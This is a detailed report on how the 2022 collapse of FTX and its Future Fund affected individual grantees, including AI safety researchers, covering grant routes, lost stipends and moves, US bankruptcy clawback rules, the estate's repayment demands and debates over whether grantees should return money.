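# How the FTX collapse affected independent AI safety researchers and individual grantees

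## How the Future Fund paid individuals, and how the payments stopped

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the company until it collapsed in November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him a year later of defrauding its customers. He was also among the largest donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity, and in 2022 his money paid for dozens of people and projects to work on reducing that danger.

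The money reached them through the Future Fund, a grant-making programme of the FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) launched it on 28 February 2022 in *Announcing the Future Fund*, with a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. They wanted to fund work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, pandemic protection, better institutions, economic growth and effective altruism itself. They explained that Bankman-Fried had set out at the age of 20 to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible in order to donate it. The other major donors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three held senior posts at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so the fund's money came, in effect, from a single source.

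### Three routes to a grant

Individuals could apply to the Future Fund through an open call that ran for three weeks, until 21 March 2022. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, confirmed when asked that professionals could apply in their own names. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69 of them, or 4%. It did not run a second open call.

Staff also picked projects themselves. These grants were few and mostly large, such as $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grant-maker.

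The third route was regranting, and it mattered most to individuals. The fund gave outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets and let them find people to fund. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* mentions a first group of 21. By June there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and at least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund expected these outsiders to know of candidates whom a small central team would miss. Regrantors did not hold the money themselves, and the fund arranged payment after approving a recommendation. They were not its employees and had no authority to speak for it, and the fund did not publish their names.

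The FTX Future Fund (2022) gave the following figures for the three routes in its June 2022 update. The amounts are rounded, so the parts do not quite add up to the total.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Under $50,000 | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 110 | 60 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 6 | 15 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 3 | 1 |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 119 | 76 |

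Of the 119 grants under $50,000, 110 came through regrantors, as did 60 of the 76 grants for AI. The small grants totaled about $2 million, averaging roughly $17,000 each. More than 20 of them, ranging from $3,000 to $20,000, let university students spend a summer on research and study, mainly in AI safety. Individuals received a small share of the fund's money but a large share of its grants, and people outside the fund's staff had found most of these individuals.

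### From recommendation to payment

The fund described in some detail a $175,000 grant to Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student whose field was biosecurity rather than AI. A regrantor came across his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, thought it promising and offered to fund full-time policy work. Leach already had an offer from a law firm and little time to answer it. The regrantor recommended the grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity over the firm.

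The FTX Future Fund's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, which Beckstead wrote in May 2022 to answer worries about careless spending, describes how the fund reviewed grants. After a staff member or regrantor recommended a grant, a staff member screened it for warning signs. If something needed a closer look, colleagues discussed legal risk, bad publicity and other possible harms. Technical experts read some proposals. A second staff member then had to endorse the grant, which also went through an independent review before final sign-off. The fund checked regrants mainly for possible harm, since the regrantor had already judged their merits, and it usually finished these checks within 72 hours.

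Applicants to the open call waited longer, though not long by the standards of most foundations. Beckstead said the fund's stated aim was to decide on most proposals within 14 days, and probably within a week if the request was under $1 million and the team understood and liked it. About 12% of applications took longer.

All these targets were for decisions, and the arrangements for payment were looser. Beckstead told applicants that the money might come from a nonprofit company called FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends gifts) or, for investments in businesses, from somewhere else. Some university research offices wanted the foundation's full legal name, postal address and charitable status before they would process an application.

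Larger recipients could also investigate the donor. Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems, was offered $7.5 million in July 2022 and turned it down after its own checks, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. A person with a $30,000 stipend has no finance department to do this. Having one probably wouldn't have helped much, because professional investors with far greater resources had looked at FTX and invested.

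Some Future Fund money came from a company rather than a charity. In May 2022 the health nonprofit 1Day Sooner received a $25,000 Future Fund grant by wire from North Dimension Inc., which six months later was among the more than 130 companies in FTX's bankruptcy. The sender's identity became relevant when recipients asked whether they could keep the money.

### Four stages of a grant

When the payments stopped, what a person stood to lose depended largely on how far along this path the grant had got.

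- Informally promised: a regrantor or staff member had told the person to expect money, but the fund had not given its final approval.
- Approved but unpaid: the fund had said yes, and no money had arrived.
- Partly paid: some of the money had arrived and the rest was still to come.
- Fully paid: the person had received the whole amount.

A committed grant is one with money still to come, whether the fund had promised it, approved it or paid part of it.

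An informal promise did not guarantee a grant. Regrantors had what the fund called discretionary budgets, but the fund screened every recommendation and could refuse it. In June 2022, the fund also thought it would probably make about $25 million of grants soon, though some details were still unsettled.

Approval was much firmer, and people acted on it. Howcroft (2023) interviewed a Cambridge PhD student for the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. The student had started his course in October, and his grant had still not arrived in November.

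Grantees who had been paid in full had received everything they were promised, but they might have to give the money back and could no longer hope for a renewal. That hope had been reasonable, because the fund paid regrantors partly based on whether it later chose to support the projects they had started. A small first grant was therefore meant as a way into longer funding.

### The week of 7 November 2022

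Payouts had stopped by about 9 November. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement and had received about $14 million from the fund, posted a forum notice offering people someone to talk to. A commenter replied that the fund had just finished a large round of regrants, so many people had been approved but not paid, and that at least one of them had heard that payouts were on hold. This account is second-hand but consistent with the regranting schedule. Regrantors' budgets were due to expire after six months, at the end of September or in October, and such deadlines tend to prompt a rush of recommendations. If this one did, an unusually large number of small grants were awaiting payment the week FTX failed.

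The commenters disagreed about what the freeze meant. Some grantees had believed that a separate legal entity already held the money committed to the Future Fund, out of reach of FTX's troubles, and they took the halt as a sign that this was not so. Another commenter replied that the halt did not show this, because no competent lawyer would let even a well-structured foundation keep paying grants once all its donations might be the proceeds of fraud. The provider of a donor-advised fund would hold back for the same reason. This seems right, so separate accounts might have protected the money in the long run but would not have kept stipends flowing that week.

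The whole team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Howcroft dates the post to 11 November, and a copy is timestamped 02:04 that day, apparently in Universal Time, when it was still the evening of the 10th in the United States. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

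### How much money, and how many individuals

The fund's last detailed count, in June, was $132 million across 262 grants and investments. By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). The only figure for the loss comes from one unnamed person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg that some $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. That figure covers organisations as well as individuals. Subtracting it from the $160 million would not show how much the fund had paid, because the fund continued to approve grants after 1 September.

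The main source for grantees' names is the fund's website, which survives in the Internet Archive. *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022) linked to the archived copies in December 2022. Grants and regrants are on separate pages, and most of the individuals appear only on the regrants page. The short entries list, for example, $37,500 for Thomas Kwa for research on AI safety, and $42,600 for Andi Peng for salary and computing costs in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

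The list is incomplete, especially for the people this report covers. The fund updated it quarterly, and Bloomberg's source said that it was due for a refresh when FTX collapsed, so the regrants of that autumn are probably missing. People whose living costs came out of an organisation's grant are not listed under their own names. Some entries were also removed. In September 2022 a forum user, vipulnaik, asked why a $470,000 grant to the nonprofit Charity Entrepreneurship had disappeared from the page since the end of August. Nor does an entry prove payment, since the research organisation MITRE had to ask the fund to take down a $485,000 grant that it had decided not to accept. The list can therefore show that the fund announced an award to someone, but not which of the four stages that person had reached.

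Howcroft used these announcements to count at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects. Her count covers all fields and excludes anyone without a university affiliation. One grantee told her that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000, a guess based on the size of online groups. By June the fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 to recipients of every kind. For the guess to be right, the fund would have had to make many more such grants over the summer and autumn, which is possible but undocumented.

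### Why individuals had less protection than employees

Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, won $1.5 million in the open call for himself, his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. Losing such a grant can end a project and the students' funding, but the professor still has a job. An independent researcher who has no post and lives on grants or savings may lose the project and the money for rent at the same time.

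Grants paid directly to individuals rarely carry the protections that employees usually have when they lose their income, though a grant paid through a university payroll might carry some of them. The rules differ between countries, but an employer normally has to give notice, or pay in place of it, and may owe severance. In the United States, unemployment insurance generally depends on a record of wages from an employer who pays into the scheme, and a grant to an individual usually creates no such record. Work visas also mostly depend on a particular employer, and a foreign researcher whose right to stay depended on a funded post or course could have that right put in doubt if the funding stopped.

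Many grantees had also given something up to take the money. The fund had asked professionals, academics and students to "step away from their current line of work or research" for problems it thought more important. Those who turned down other jobs could not count on getting them back, since an offer from a law firm, for example, does not stay open for a year.

Grantees also had no one left with the authority to help them. The regrantor who had made the offer had never worked for the fund, and the staff who had approved it were gone. Grantees got an email address instead of notice, and the former staff promised to answer questions sent there as best they could, in their personal capacities.

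## What people lost: stipends, tuition, salaries and moves

Grantees who wanted help first had to work out how much they had lost, starting from the figure in the award email. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest remaining funder of AI safety, invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply to it. Applicants had to enter the total grant and the amount "committed but not received yet" on its form. One applicant asked whether the total meant the sum they had requested or the sum the fund had promised. They also asked whether the second figure meant money the fund had failed to pay, or the salaries and other costs the grantee had taken on because they expected to be paid.

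How much grantees lost depended on how far they had gone with plans that relied on the money. Someone who had been awarded $50,000 and changed nothing in their life lost only money they had never received, and owed nothing. Someone with a $20,000 grant who had signed a lease and hired an assistant could end up in debt. People could also lose things that don't appear in a budget, such as a job that an employer had since given to someone else. Under the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues, a commenter called Pagw observed that quite a lot of people and organisations seemed to have made plans around money that now looked unlikely to arrive.

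### Tuition and a university place

The best-documented case is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge PhD student, whose field was the philosophy of computer science rather than AI safety. The fund had approved a grant of $158,000 but had paid none of it when FTX failed. According to Howcroft, the money was for tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year, and Kettnaker expected the doctorate to take four years.

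That comes to £45,000 a year, or £180,000 for the whole degree. At the exchange rate in Howcroft's article, $158,000 was worth about £126,900, enough for 2.8 years, so he would have been about £53,000 short even if the fund had paid in full. Howcroft does not explain the gap, but the fund may have meant to pay for three years. Three years would have cost £135,000, which is almost exactly $158,000 at $1.17 to the pound, roughly the rate in late August 2022. Doctoral funding in Britain often runs out before the thesis is finished, so an unfunded fourth year would not have been unusual.

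Nearly all of the $158,000 was for later costs, which he avoided by leaving. He started in October and left on 1 February, so he had needed about four months' living money, or £6,000 at the rate of his stipend. He also faced at least one term's tuition, about £9,000 if the bill was a third of the annual fee. Together these costs come to about £15,000, or a little under $19,000. Howcroft does not say who covered them. Neither the $158,000 nor the $19,000 includes the value of his place on the course, which was the main thing he stood to lose.

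He had expected the grant to arrive in time for his first end-of-term bill. He did not realise at first that the news about FTX affected him, and later recalled the moment when "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. That was 81 days after the bankruptcy filing, but he probably had less time than that, since the college is unlikely to have set the deadline on the day of the filing. Most doctoral funding is awarded once a year for courses that begin in the autumn, so a student who needs money by January has few places to apply. He found no other funding, asked for his place to be put on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left the next day.

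Reuters described him as having dropped out, but when the article appeared in April 2023 his place was still on hold, so he could have returned. There appears to be no later published account of whether he went back that October. His PhD was certainly interrupted, but it is unknown whether he had to abandon it.

### Rent

In the days after the collapse, a forum user called Hamish Doodles put together *FTX FAQ*. One of the questions was "I needed my FTX money to pay the rent!", so he evidently expected some readers to be in that position.

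Some people depended on the fund in more than one way. One grantee, who did not give his field, wrote that week that he had received a small grant in his own name and was also in a programme that the Future Fund had paid for. The programme covered his housing, among other things, and was worth much more to him than the grant. A count of unpaid grants would leave him out because his own had arrived, but he could have lost his housing if the programme had run out of money.

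### A salary, two jobs and the right to live in Belgium

Markus Amalthea Magnuson was about to get a salary from the Altruistic Agency, which he had founded in January 2022 to give free technical help to charities and other groups in effective altruism. A software developer with more than 15 years' experience, he fixed websites, checked security and advised on software. Some of his clients worked on existential risk, but he provided technical support and did not do AI safety research himself. The EA Infrastructure Fund supported him for the first half of the year. In that time he helped about 45 organisations and individuals, and he estimated that he had saved the organisations at least 900 hours of work.

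One of the people Magnuson had helped turned out to be a Future Fund regrantor, who suggested that he propose a larger version of the agency. He spent much of the summer on the proposal. He wanted to use the grant to hire a full-time developer and a full-time director of operations, and to run the agency himself as executive director. Until then he had worked through his own one-person company. If the grant came through, the new organisation would give him an employment contract and a salary, which would also meet the requirements for residency in Belgium, where he had decided to move from Amsterdam.

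Magnuson called the money an outstanding grant and believed he had funding for 2023. But he had not signed a contract, and the fund had not finished its checks, because the new organisation did not yet legally exist. He and a legal consultant had chosen to make it a public interest foundation, a Belgian type of nonprofit that needs approval by royal decree and takes longer to set up than a private foundation. Until the approval came, he could not open the bank account he needed to complete the checks and receive the money. He was still waiting on Wednesday 9 November, when he got confirmation that payouts had stopped.

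Because the paperwork kept him from getting the money, he stayed out of the bankruptcy. He wrote a few days later that he had probably "dodged a bullet", and that he would rather lose a year than find he had built his organisation on the proceeds of a possible crime. If the approval had come in September, he might have had two employees by November and no way to keep paying them.

A second grant from the Infrastructure Fund was paying for Magnuson's time while he set up the foundation, but his funding for the following year was gone, and he had to start raising money again "just to solve my own income situation". The developer and operations director he had not yet hired also lost jobs, in a sense, though they may never have known it, and no list of grantees would include them.

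### When the worst case is an ordinary job

A grantee who commented under *FTX FAQ* was more worried about time than money. The fund had approved this person's grant but transferred nothing, and the grantee asked whether another funder would now look at the application. The comments don't say what field the grantee worked in. Someone replied, openly guessing, that many people were probably in the same situation, including some who had already made "important and irreversible decisions" because they expected the funding. The replier advised anyone without an urgent need to wait a few weeks and ask again.

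The grantee couldn't wait a few weeks because they thought their co-founder might leave in the meantime. They had written to one address for help the day before and had heard nothing. Other users suggested a new scheme for emergency grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that made many small grants to individuals. The grantee doubted the emergency scheme was meant for them, since it was for people in an existential financial crisis and their own worst case was "going back to 'normal' jobs".

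This loss is much milder than Kettnaker's, and the grantee said so. But a co-founder who takes another job in December is unlikely to be free in March, when a new funder might approve the grant, so for a two-person project a late approval can be as bad as a rejection. Employable people with modest needs could still lose the project their grant was meant to fund, and they were the least likely to ask for emergency help.

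### Jobs given up and moves abroad

A freelance researcher who had received Future Fund money herself later wrote about a woman she knew who had quit her job and moved to another country, assuming the FTX money would always be there. After the collapse, the woman had to pay to move home and rebuild her life. The story is second-hand and doesn't include her name, her field or any sums of money. The woman had apparently received at least part of her grant, because the researcher discusses whether she should return some of it.

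The researcher thought the woman's move was a stupid decision even without the fraud. She has a point, since every grant ends, and anyone who emigrates for one is betting on a renewal or on finding work in the new country. But the fund had openly urged people to leave their existing careers. A grant that ends on schedule also gives people months to look for work and see out a lease. When the funder fails, they lose those months and have to pay to go home just as their income stops.

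The researcher's own loss was much smaller, because her grant was one of several sources of income, whereas the woman who moved had given up her job. The researcher was used to having several clients at once, or none, and kept savings for the gaps. When she heard that FTX was in trouble, she stopped the project it was paying for.

An anonymous forum post, *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism*, is the fullest first-person account of this kind of loss. After receiving funding, the writer left a good job and moved to another city, and then their main source of funding collapsed. They do not name the funder, but commenters took it to be FTX. They do not state their field, but had spent years on "issues like the potential AI apocalypse". The grant was probably at least partly paid, since the funding had begun. By the time of writing, they were back in their home country and trying to start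 again as a freelancer or entrepreneur.

Little of the post is about money. The writer had neglected friendships and relationships outside the movement for years, and when the funding ended, nobody inside it got in touch. They felt "ghosted and unsupported" despite promises of help. They became severely depressed and were in therapy, a large new expense that they asked the community to help with. They described their background as humble and said they had no traditional support system. It is hard to know how much of this the lost grant caused, since the writer also blames over-commitment that began long before the loss. But the over-commitment made the loss worse, because their work and nearly all their friends were in the movement.

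The commenters disagreed about whether the movement had failed such people. One recalled a scam that had cost a few hundred members of another community more than $500 each and stranded them in Las Vegas. Other members organised donations within hours and got them home. Another commenter thought effective altruists would have done the same for people stuck at a conference, but said the FTX collapse was different because those affected were not all in one place. The same commenter wondered whether someone could have contacted every grantee individually. That would have been difficult for anyone but the fund's former staff, because the public list of grants was incomplete.

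The anonymous writer and the woman who moved countries may be the same person, since both left a job, moved for a grant and later went home. Nothing confirms this, but the two accounts should not be counted as coming from two people.

### How little AI safety researchers have said

None of these people is known to have been an AI safety researcher. Affected grantees had good reason to read the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues, but none of its well over a hundred comments is from someone who says they lost a stipend for AI safety research. Many of the comments are about who had known what about Bankman-Fried. Linda Linsefors asked there how much committed money would go unpaid and how it was divided between causes. An answer would have shown how hard the collapse hit AI safety, but nobody replied to her.

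The fund had made grants to individual AI safety researchers. Some of these grants had probably ended before the collapse. Students with summer stipends, for instance, should have received and spent the money well before November. Other grantees may have quickly found a new funder or returned to a job or degree without writing about it. Open Philanthropy later recommended a total of $753,162 for the career transition plans of individual Future Fund grantees. It didn't break this down by field, but the total suggests that more people needed help than described their losses publicly.

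They also had reasons to keep quiet. The anonymous writer asked readers not to make contact. Under the resignation post, someone asked Ozzie Gooen what should happen to any leaders who had been complicit or negligent. He replied that his own funding traced back to these people through several layers, and that it was like being asked to write publicly about his boss. Another commenter, Arepo, hoped to do more work funded by the movement and suspected that criticising CEA was harming his prospects. Both were talking about criticising leaders, which is riskier than saying that one has lost a stipend. Still, a researcher who needed a new grant from the same small circle of funders might well have preferred to explain the situation in an application rather than in public.

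The closest thing in the thread to a loss in AI safety involves the AI Worldview Prize, a contest the fund had been running for writing about how dangerous advanced AI was likely to be and how soon it might arrive. A commenter called Remmelt asked whether anyone would still judge the entries. The fund had not promised money to any particular entrant, so none of the four grant stages applies, but people had already written entries.

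A commenter called Jason argued that it is worse to leave people unpaid for finished work than to withdraw a grant for work they have not begun. He admitted that it was unclear how this applied to a prize, where entrants only ever have a chance of being paid. Another commenter, Geuss, did not see why the prize should come before the fund's other obligations and thought many other projects had at least as good a claim. Someone with rent due and a stipend only half paid would probably have agreed with Geuss. A commenter on *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* later recalled that Open Philanthropy had picked up an AI safety prize contest, so it may have judged at least some of this work.

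### Money in the bank that grantees would not spend

Grantees could also lose the use of money they had already received. Peter Slattery wrote in a comment on the resignation post that he had recently received a regrant and would not spend it for now. Another user told him to leave it alone for quite some time, if not for good, because he might have to pay it back. Slattery did not mention his field or say whether he expected more payments.

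Grantees who had been paid did not know whether they would have to return the money. This was an inconvenience for those with a salary, but those who lived on the grant had to either leave it untouched and find next month's rent elsewhere, or spend it and risk owing it back later. They also could not work out how much they had lost until they knew whether the money was theirs.

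## Whether money already received could be kept

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people running the bankruptcy can demand the return of some of the money it paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. Clawbacks exist because a failing company might pay its favourite creditors first or give its money away, leaving less for everyone else it owes. The recipient need not have done anything wrong, so an honest grantee could face a clawback from the FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt FTX companies and the managers and lawyers who recover assets for their customers and other creditors.

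The estate had two main kinds of claim. One covers debts a company pays shortly before it fails, and the other mostly covers money it gives away.

### Debts paid in the last 90 days

A preference is a payment that puts one creditor ahead of the others just before a bankruptcy. Under section 547 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024), the estate can undo a payment that meets five conditions:

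- It went to a creditor or benefited one.
- It settled a debt that the company already owed.
- The company was insolvent at the time, which roughly means that it owed more than it owned.
- The company paid within 90 days before the filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director.
- The creditor got more than they would have received in a liquidation.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so the 90 days before the filing began on 13 August. The law presumes that a company was insolvent during that period, and a creditor who disagrees has to produce evidence.

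Whether a grantee was a creditor depends on how binding the fund's promise was. American courts rarely enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but they may enforce one that was part of a bargain or that someone relied on to their detriment. If a grantee had signed an agreement to do a year's research for $40,000, the fund arguably owed the money from then on, and a payment in September would have settled an existing debt. If the fund had only offered a gift and could still change its mind, there was no debt, so the payment was not a preference. The estate could still try to recover the money through its other kind of claim, which is designed for gifts.

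One defence lets a creditor keep a payment made in the ordinary course of business, but the Future Fund was only nine months old and had hardly had time to establish what was ordinary. Another protects a payment received in immediate exchange for something of new value. Forum users with some legal knowledge doubted that this would help, because charitable work puts no money back into FTX. One of them thought a grantee might argue that the donation had improved FTX's reputation, but it would be hard to persuade defrauded customers that this had benefited them.

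The smallest grants had firmer protection. In a business bankruptcy, the estate cannot recover a preference from someone whose payments totalled less than a fixed sum. That sum was $7,575 from April 2022, according to the U.S. Code notes, so a student with a $5,000 stipend was below it. Before suing, the estate must also consider any defences it could reasonably know about.

### Gifts made in the last two years

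The other kind of claim is for a fraudulent transfer, under section 548, which does not require fraud by the recipient. The estate can undo a payment that the company made to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Whatever the company intended, the estate can also undo a payment for which the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value", if the company was insolvent, became insolvent as a result, was left with too little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay.

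This claim goes back two years from the filing, to November 2020, so every grant the Future Fund ever made was within reach.

A donation fits the description well, since the donor gets little or nothing back. The estate would still have had to prove the rest. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, courts do not presume insolvency in these cases, although they do for preferences, and intent to defraud requires clear and convincing evidence. In November 2022 outsiders did not know when FTX's losses had begun, so they could not tell how easily the estate might prove that FTX was already insolvent in, say, May.

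Section 548 protects some charitable gifts, but only those that a natural person makes to a qualifying charity, religious body or public institution. It therefore does not protect grants from an FTX company or grants to an independent researcher.

The main defence lets people who took the money in good faith keep as much of it as they gave value for. Most grantees could easily show good faith, because they had no way of knowing about the fraud. Value was harder to show, because the recipient must have given it to the company that went bankrupt. A landlord who rented FTX an office had clearly done so, but a researcher who wrote a paper on AI alignment would find it difficult to show that Alameda Research had gained from it, even if the paper was useful.

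A grantee with a binding agreement had a better defence, because paying off a debt counts as value. But section 548 lets the estate challenge obligations as well as payments, so it could have argued that FTX got too little in return for signing the agreement. The agreement would also have helped the estate bring a preference claim if the money had arrived after 13 August.

### A stipend in May and a stipend in September

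Suppose an FTX company that later went bankrupt paid $20,000 directly to one researcher on 15 May 2022 and the same amount to another on 15 September, and neither researcher was an insider.

| | Paid on 15 May | Paid on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Days before the filing | 180 | 57 |
| Preference claim | Too early | Possible, if the payment settled an existing debt |
| Fraudulent transfer claim | Possible, but the estate must prove insolvency or intent to defraud | The same |
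| Usual deadline for suing | November 2024 | November 2024 |

The second researcher was more exposed to a repayment claim, but not necessarily likely to lose one. In the week after the filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel told grantees that anyone paid by a bankrupt FTX company in the last 90 days would probably receive a request to return some or all of the money. A forum user replied that lawyers had told them preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another user pointed out that both could be right, since a demand letter costs almost nothing to send and the recipient may have a good defense.

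The 90-day and two-year periods in the table count backwards from the filing and determine which payments the estate can challenge. The last row gives the deadline for suing, which section 546 of the U.S. Code normally sets at two years after the filing date in a voluntary bankruptcy like FTX's. The researcher who received the May 2022 stipend therefore had to wait until November 2024 for it to be safe, rather than May 2024. The wait could be longer, because recipients sometimes agree to extend the deadline during negotiations.

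### Which company had sent the money

Many of the grants were paid by FTX Foundation Inc., a nonprofit that was not among the companies in the original bankruptcy filing. One grantee found the name "FTX Philanthropy, Inc." on both the grant agreement and the bank transfer. Delaware's company register lists the same nonprofit under that name, which was not in the bankruptcy either. However, 1Day Sooner's $25,000 came from North Dimension, which was in the bankruptcy.

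The estate could still try to recover a payment made by the nonprofit. Section 550 lets an estate pursue later recipients of money as well as the first (FindLaw, 2024). In *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability*, Lowenthal (2020) gives the example of an entity that receives a fraudulent transfer of cash and passes it on to a third party, who can then be liable. If Alameda had donated to the nonprofit, which then paid a researcher's stipend, the researcher was in the position of that third party.

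But the researcher would have been better off than someone Alameda had paid directly. The 90-day test would apply to the date Alameda paid the nonprofit, so a September stipend might have fallen outside it if the money came from a spring donation. That donation was also more likely to be a gift than the payment of a debt, and a gift can't be a preference. Later recipients also have their own defence if they took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could undo the original transfer. The value need not have gone to the bankrupt company, so a researcher could argue that they gave value by doing the work the nonprofit paid for. However, later recipients could face claims for longer, because an estate that undoes a transfer can have up to a year from then to pursue them, which in principle could run past November 2024.

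Recovering money from grantees outside the United States could also be harder. The estate could sue a researcher in Cambridge, England, in an American court, but the researcher could dispute that court's authority. If the estate won by default, it might have to ask a British court to enforce the judgment. Lawyers who prepared guidance for grantees thought this would be worthwhile only for larger sums.

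### What the estate asked for

On 19 December 2022 FTX, by then under new management, invited recipients of donations and similar payments to return them. It threatened to sue those who did not and to seek interest from the day it sued. It also warned recipients that giving the same amount to someone else, including a charity, would not stop it from recovering the money from them. A grantee who gave a $20,000 stipend to a food bank could still have owed FTX $20,000.

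Carelessly returning money to the estate carried a similar risk. Open Philanthropy's legal team advised people to speak to a bankruptcy lawyer first and to get a written release from further claims in exchange for the money. This was sensible advice for a nonprofit with $1 million, but a grantee with $5,000 left over could have spent a good part of it on the lawyer.

On 5 February 2023, FTX (2023) announced that it was writing confidentially to politicians, political funds and other recipients, asking them to return money they had received by 28 February. The request covered payments from Bankman-Fried and other senior figures as well as the bankrupt companies, so a grant from a board member's donor-advised fund was not obviously exempt. The announcement did not mention the Future Fund.

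Two months later, Mark Felger, a lawyer at the American firm Cozen O'Connor, told Howcroft that about a dozen people in Europe and the United States had contacted him about Future Fund money. They had received between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. Another grantee, a student in the United States with more than $150,000, was already trying to return it.

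The demands later reached smaller recipients. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote that she knew of many grantees who had received less than $50,000 and were sent clawback letters. She did not say how many were individuals or whether they paid.

The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. According to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), the estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group. The firm had pursued the largest donations first and worked down, joining with a second firm, Landis, on smaller ones. Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that pursuing the very smallest would probably cost more than it recovered.

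Without going to court, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, an average of a little under $1.4 million each. The Future Fund's grants under $50,000 had averaged about $17,000, and a legal fight over that much could easily cost more than the grant itself. This must have reassured people with small stipends, but the passage on donations gives no cut-off. Someone with a $30,000 grant who got a letter from the estate could not tell whether its lawyers would pursue the claim or drop it if nobody answered. Open Philanthropy's counsel suggested that anyone already working with a bankruptcy lawyer show them the finding.

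### After November 2024

As the deadline arrived, the estate filed more than thirty suits within a few days. White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, reports that several were against political action committees and nonprofits.

There appears to be no published account of the estate suing an individual Future Fund grantee. This is weak evidence that it never did, since a suit over a stipend would attract little press and might be settled quickly. Only a search of the court's records could rule it out. But the estate's reasoning about costs makes a suit over a small grant unlikely, and for most recipients the threat probably ended that month.

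The court has since ruled on at least one dispute about FTX's charity, though it did not concern a grantee. *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11* (Geoghegan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 over money donated to the charity.

The freelance researcher whose acquaintance had moved abroad for a grant was one of those who waited. In the summer of 2022 she had received two grants totalling $33,000 to find and train research analysts or assistants. The money arrived in full and early enough to fall outside the 90 days. By November she had about a fifth of it left, roughly $6,600. She later got one email that claimed to be from the estate, but oddities in it made her suspect a scam, so she ignored it, and nobody followed up.

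When the deadline passed, the other grantees she knew were keeping their money and seemed confident that this was fine. She did nothing for a few months, then decided she did not want hers. She wrote for months to the estate's address for voluntary returns and got no reply. She planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, if a public post also failed to get the estate's attention within a month.

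### Whether finished work earns stolen money

On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, grantees had begun arguing about what they morally owed, whatever the law required. In *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, sawyer (2022) wanted to discuss this before the facts were settled, because people would later be tempted to find reasons to keep the money. At the time, sawyer worked for BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk and had received FTX money, and expected to return that money if it turned out to come from immoral conduct, even if this meant cancelling projects. But FTX might also have made honest profits, and nobody could tell whether a particular grant had been funded by those or by immoral conduct.

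A commenter called Jason compared a grant from stolen deposits to a stolen car. If a thief gives your car away, the recipient can't keep it after learning it was stolen, even if it passed through several people first. But someone who paid a fair price for the car without knowing it was stolen has a strong moral claim to it, because undoing the sale would leave them out of pocket. A grantee who has already done the work is in a similar position. Jason therefore wanted to recover only money that grantees had neither spent nor irrevocably committed, and only if it turned out that FTX was already misusing deposits when it made the grant.

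Geoffrey Miller doubted that guilt could pass down a chain of payments from FTX. Grantees had paid rent with their stipends, and nobody thought their landlords should return it. Jason could answer that the landlords had provided housing in exchange, because his test was whether the recipient had given something up. That test explains the difference between a landlord and a grantee with unspent money better than counting the steps between them and FTX.

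Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fullest defence of grantees in a forum post the same week. He argued that they should not harm themselves by returning money, and linked to the post in sawyer's discussion as his full answer. He thought he had received no direct funding from the Future Fund, and later added that FTX had reimbursed him for accommodation during a stay in the Bahamas.

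Yudkowsky compared grantees to FTX's electricity company, which had been paid for its service. Nobody expected it to compensate FTX's customers. In his view, plumbers who had worked on FTX's building could keep their wages too. He thought people demanded more of grantees because they expected anyone who works for a good cause to be a martyr. Many grantees had already accepted less pay than they could have earned elsewhere, and he argued that this gave no one a right to further sacrifices.

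This is a strong argument for keeping payment for finished work, and Jason would have agreed with most of it. But Yudkowsky thought it might be right for a grantee who could no longer do the work to return some of the money, once it was clear that the money would reach FTX's customers.

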